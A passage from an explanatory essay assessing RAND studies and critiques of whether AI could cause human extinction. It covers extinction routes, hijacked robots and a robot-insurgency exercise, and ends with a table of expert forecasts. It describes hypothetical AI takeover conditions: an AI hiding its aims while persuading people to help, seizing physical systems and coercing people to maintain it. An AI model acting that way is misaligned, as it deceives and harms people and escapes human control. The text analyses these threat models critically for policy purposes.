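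A RAND team took the opposite approach in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), examining particular routes to extinction in detail. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes the project as wargames, but in Scientific American Vermeer describes three researchers analysing scenarios. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They examined whether an AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change, but not whether it would try.

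The team used physical bounds wherever it could. It concluded that even detonating all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors, partly because they couldn't irradiate all usable farmland. Extinction through disease or extremely powerful greenhouse gases seemed immensely difficult but possible. To cause extinction, an AI would need to have that aim, control the relevant physical systems, be able to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to keep operating without people.

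The last of these raises the problem of self-maintenance and supply again because, as Vermeer explains, society would collapse before everyone was dead, and the AI would have to keep acting after that. The team didn't examine robots as the main weapon, so its study can't settle whether a robot army could cause extinction. The study also covered only three kinds of threat, so it could have missed others.

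*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, objects that an AI already in control would not need to hurry. It could force some people to kill others, and could keep trying for as long as it stayed in power. This weakens any argument based on how hard it would be to kill everyone at once. Coerced workers could also maintain the AI's machines for a long time, so it might not need robot mechanics until the end. But the argument depends on the AI gaining and keeping control, which is the hardest part to establish.

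In another RAND study, *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) consider what would happen if a hostile state or AI took over robots that people had already bought. They warn that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving an enemy. The attacker wouldn't have to build the robots, and their owners would have maintained them.

This is a more plausible use of robots than an AI building its own army, but the number of machines exaggerates the danger. Vermeer and colleagues added together figures for mobile robots, self-driving vehicles and drones, most of which can't handle a weapon or open a door. The worst attacks they describe also assume AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Their proposed safeguards include designing robots for specialised jobs and banning especially risky combinations of abilities, which would limit what a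 hijacker could do with any one machine.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on an exercise about a "robot insurgency". RAND explains elsewhere that the scenario also included attacks on control systems for water and power supplies. Participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. Exercises like this can reveal how unprepared a government is, but they start by assuming that the attack has worked, so they are not evidence that it could.

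Some experts estimate the probability of catastrophe from AI, known as p(doom), instead of working through scenarios. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cautions that there is no scientific method for calculating it, and that people use "doom" to mean anything from the collapse of civilisation to human extinction. Vermeer's team doubted that such estimates were much use to policymakers.

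### What experts' dates refer to

Experts have estimated several dates for humanoids and AI, but hardly any of these estimates refer to an autonomous killer robot. The table lists what each one covers.

| Source and date | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Special Competitive Studies Program, an American think tank, 2024 | Within a decade, "increasingly feasible" | Widespread use of humanoids, mostly civilian |
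| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, 2024 | Possibly before 2030 | AI that can do any intellectual task a person can |
| Researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology, August 2025 | Five to ten years, so 2030 to 2035 | Equipment for a modelled attack on a building, alongside soldiers |
| Rodney Brooks, 2025 | More than ten years | Profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity |
| Malcolm Davis, Australian Strategic Policy Institute, September 2026 | Five to ten years, so 2031 to 2036 | Humanoids as practical battlefield systems |
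| Ajeya Cotra | More likely than not within ten years | AI and machines that could maintain themselves and expand without people |
| Timothy B. Lee | Median of 50 years | The same |

The Chinese figure is an assumption in a study of tactics. According to The Indian Express, the researchers didn't specify the robots' weapons, their rules for opening fire or how they would treat civilians. Davis's similar estimate was his own cautious judgement. A remotely controlled humanoid that carried ammunition up a staircase might satisfy him, although it would meet none of the five requirements.

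Vermeer and colleagues cite Altman's date but add that surveys of AI researchers give later ones and that experts disagree. The date is for software, so even if Altman is right, companies would still have to build the robots. People who expect an industrial explosion will think this could happen quickly, while those who give more weight to Ford's experience will expect a long delay.

In a November 2025 commentary, Wang Yonghua, a researcher at China's Academy of Military Sciences, gave conditions but no date. The Indian Express reports that he wanted to see technical breakthroughs in movement, perception and intelligence, lower manufacturing costs, and industrial-scale production. Production has risen and prices have fallen, and outsiders can track both fairly well. Movement has also improved, at least in robots running on a track. Perception and intelligence in combat are much harder to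 check, because armies have little reason to publish their failures.
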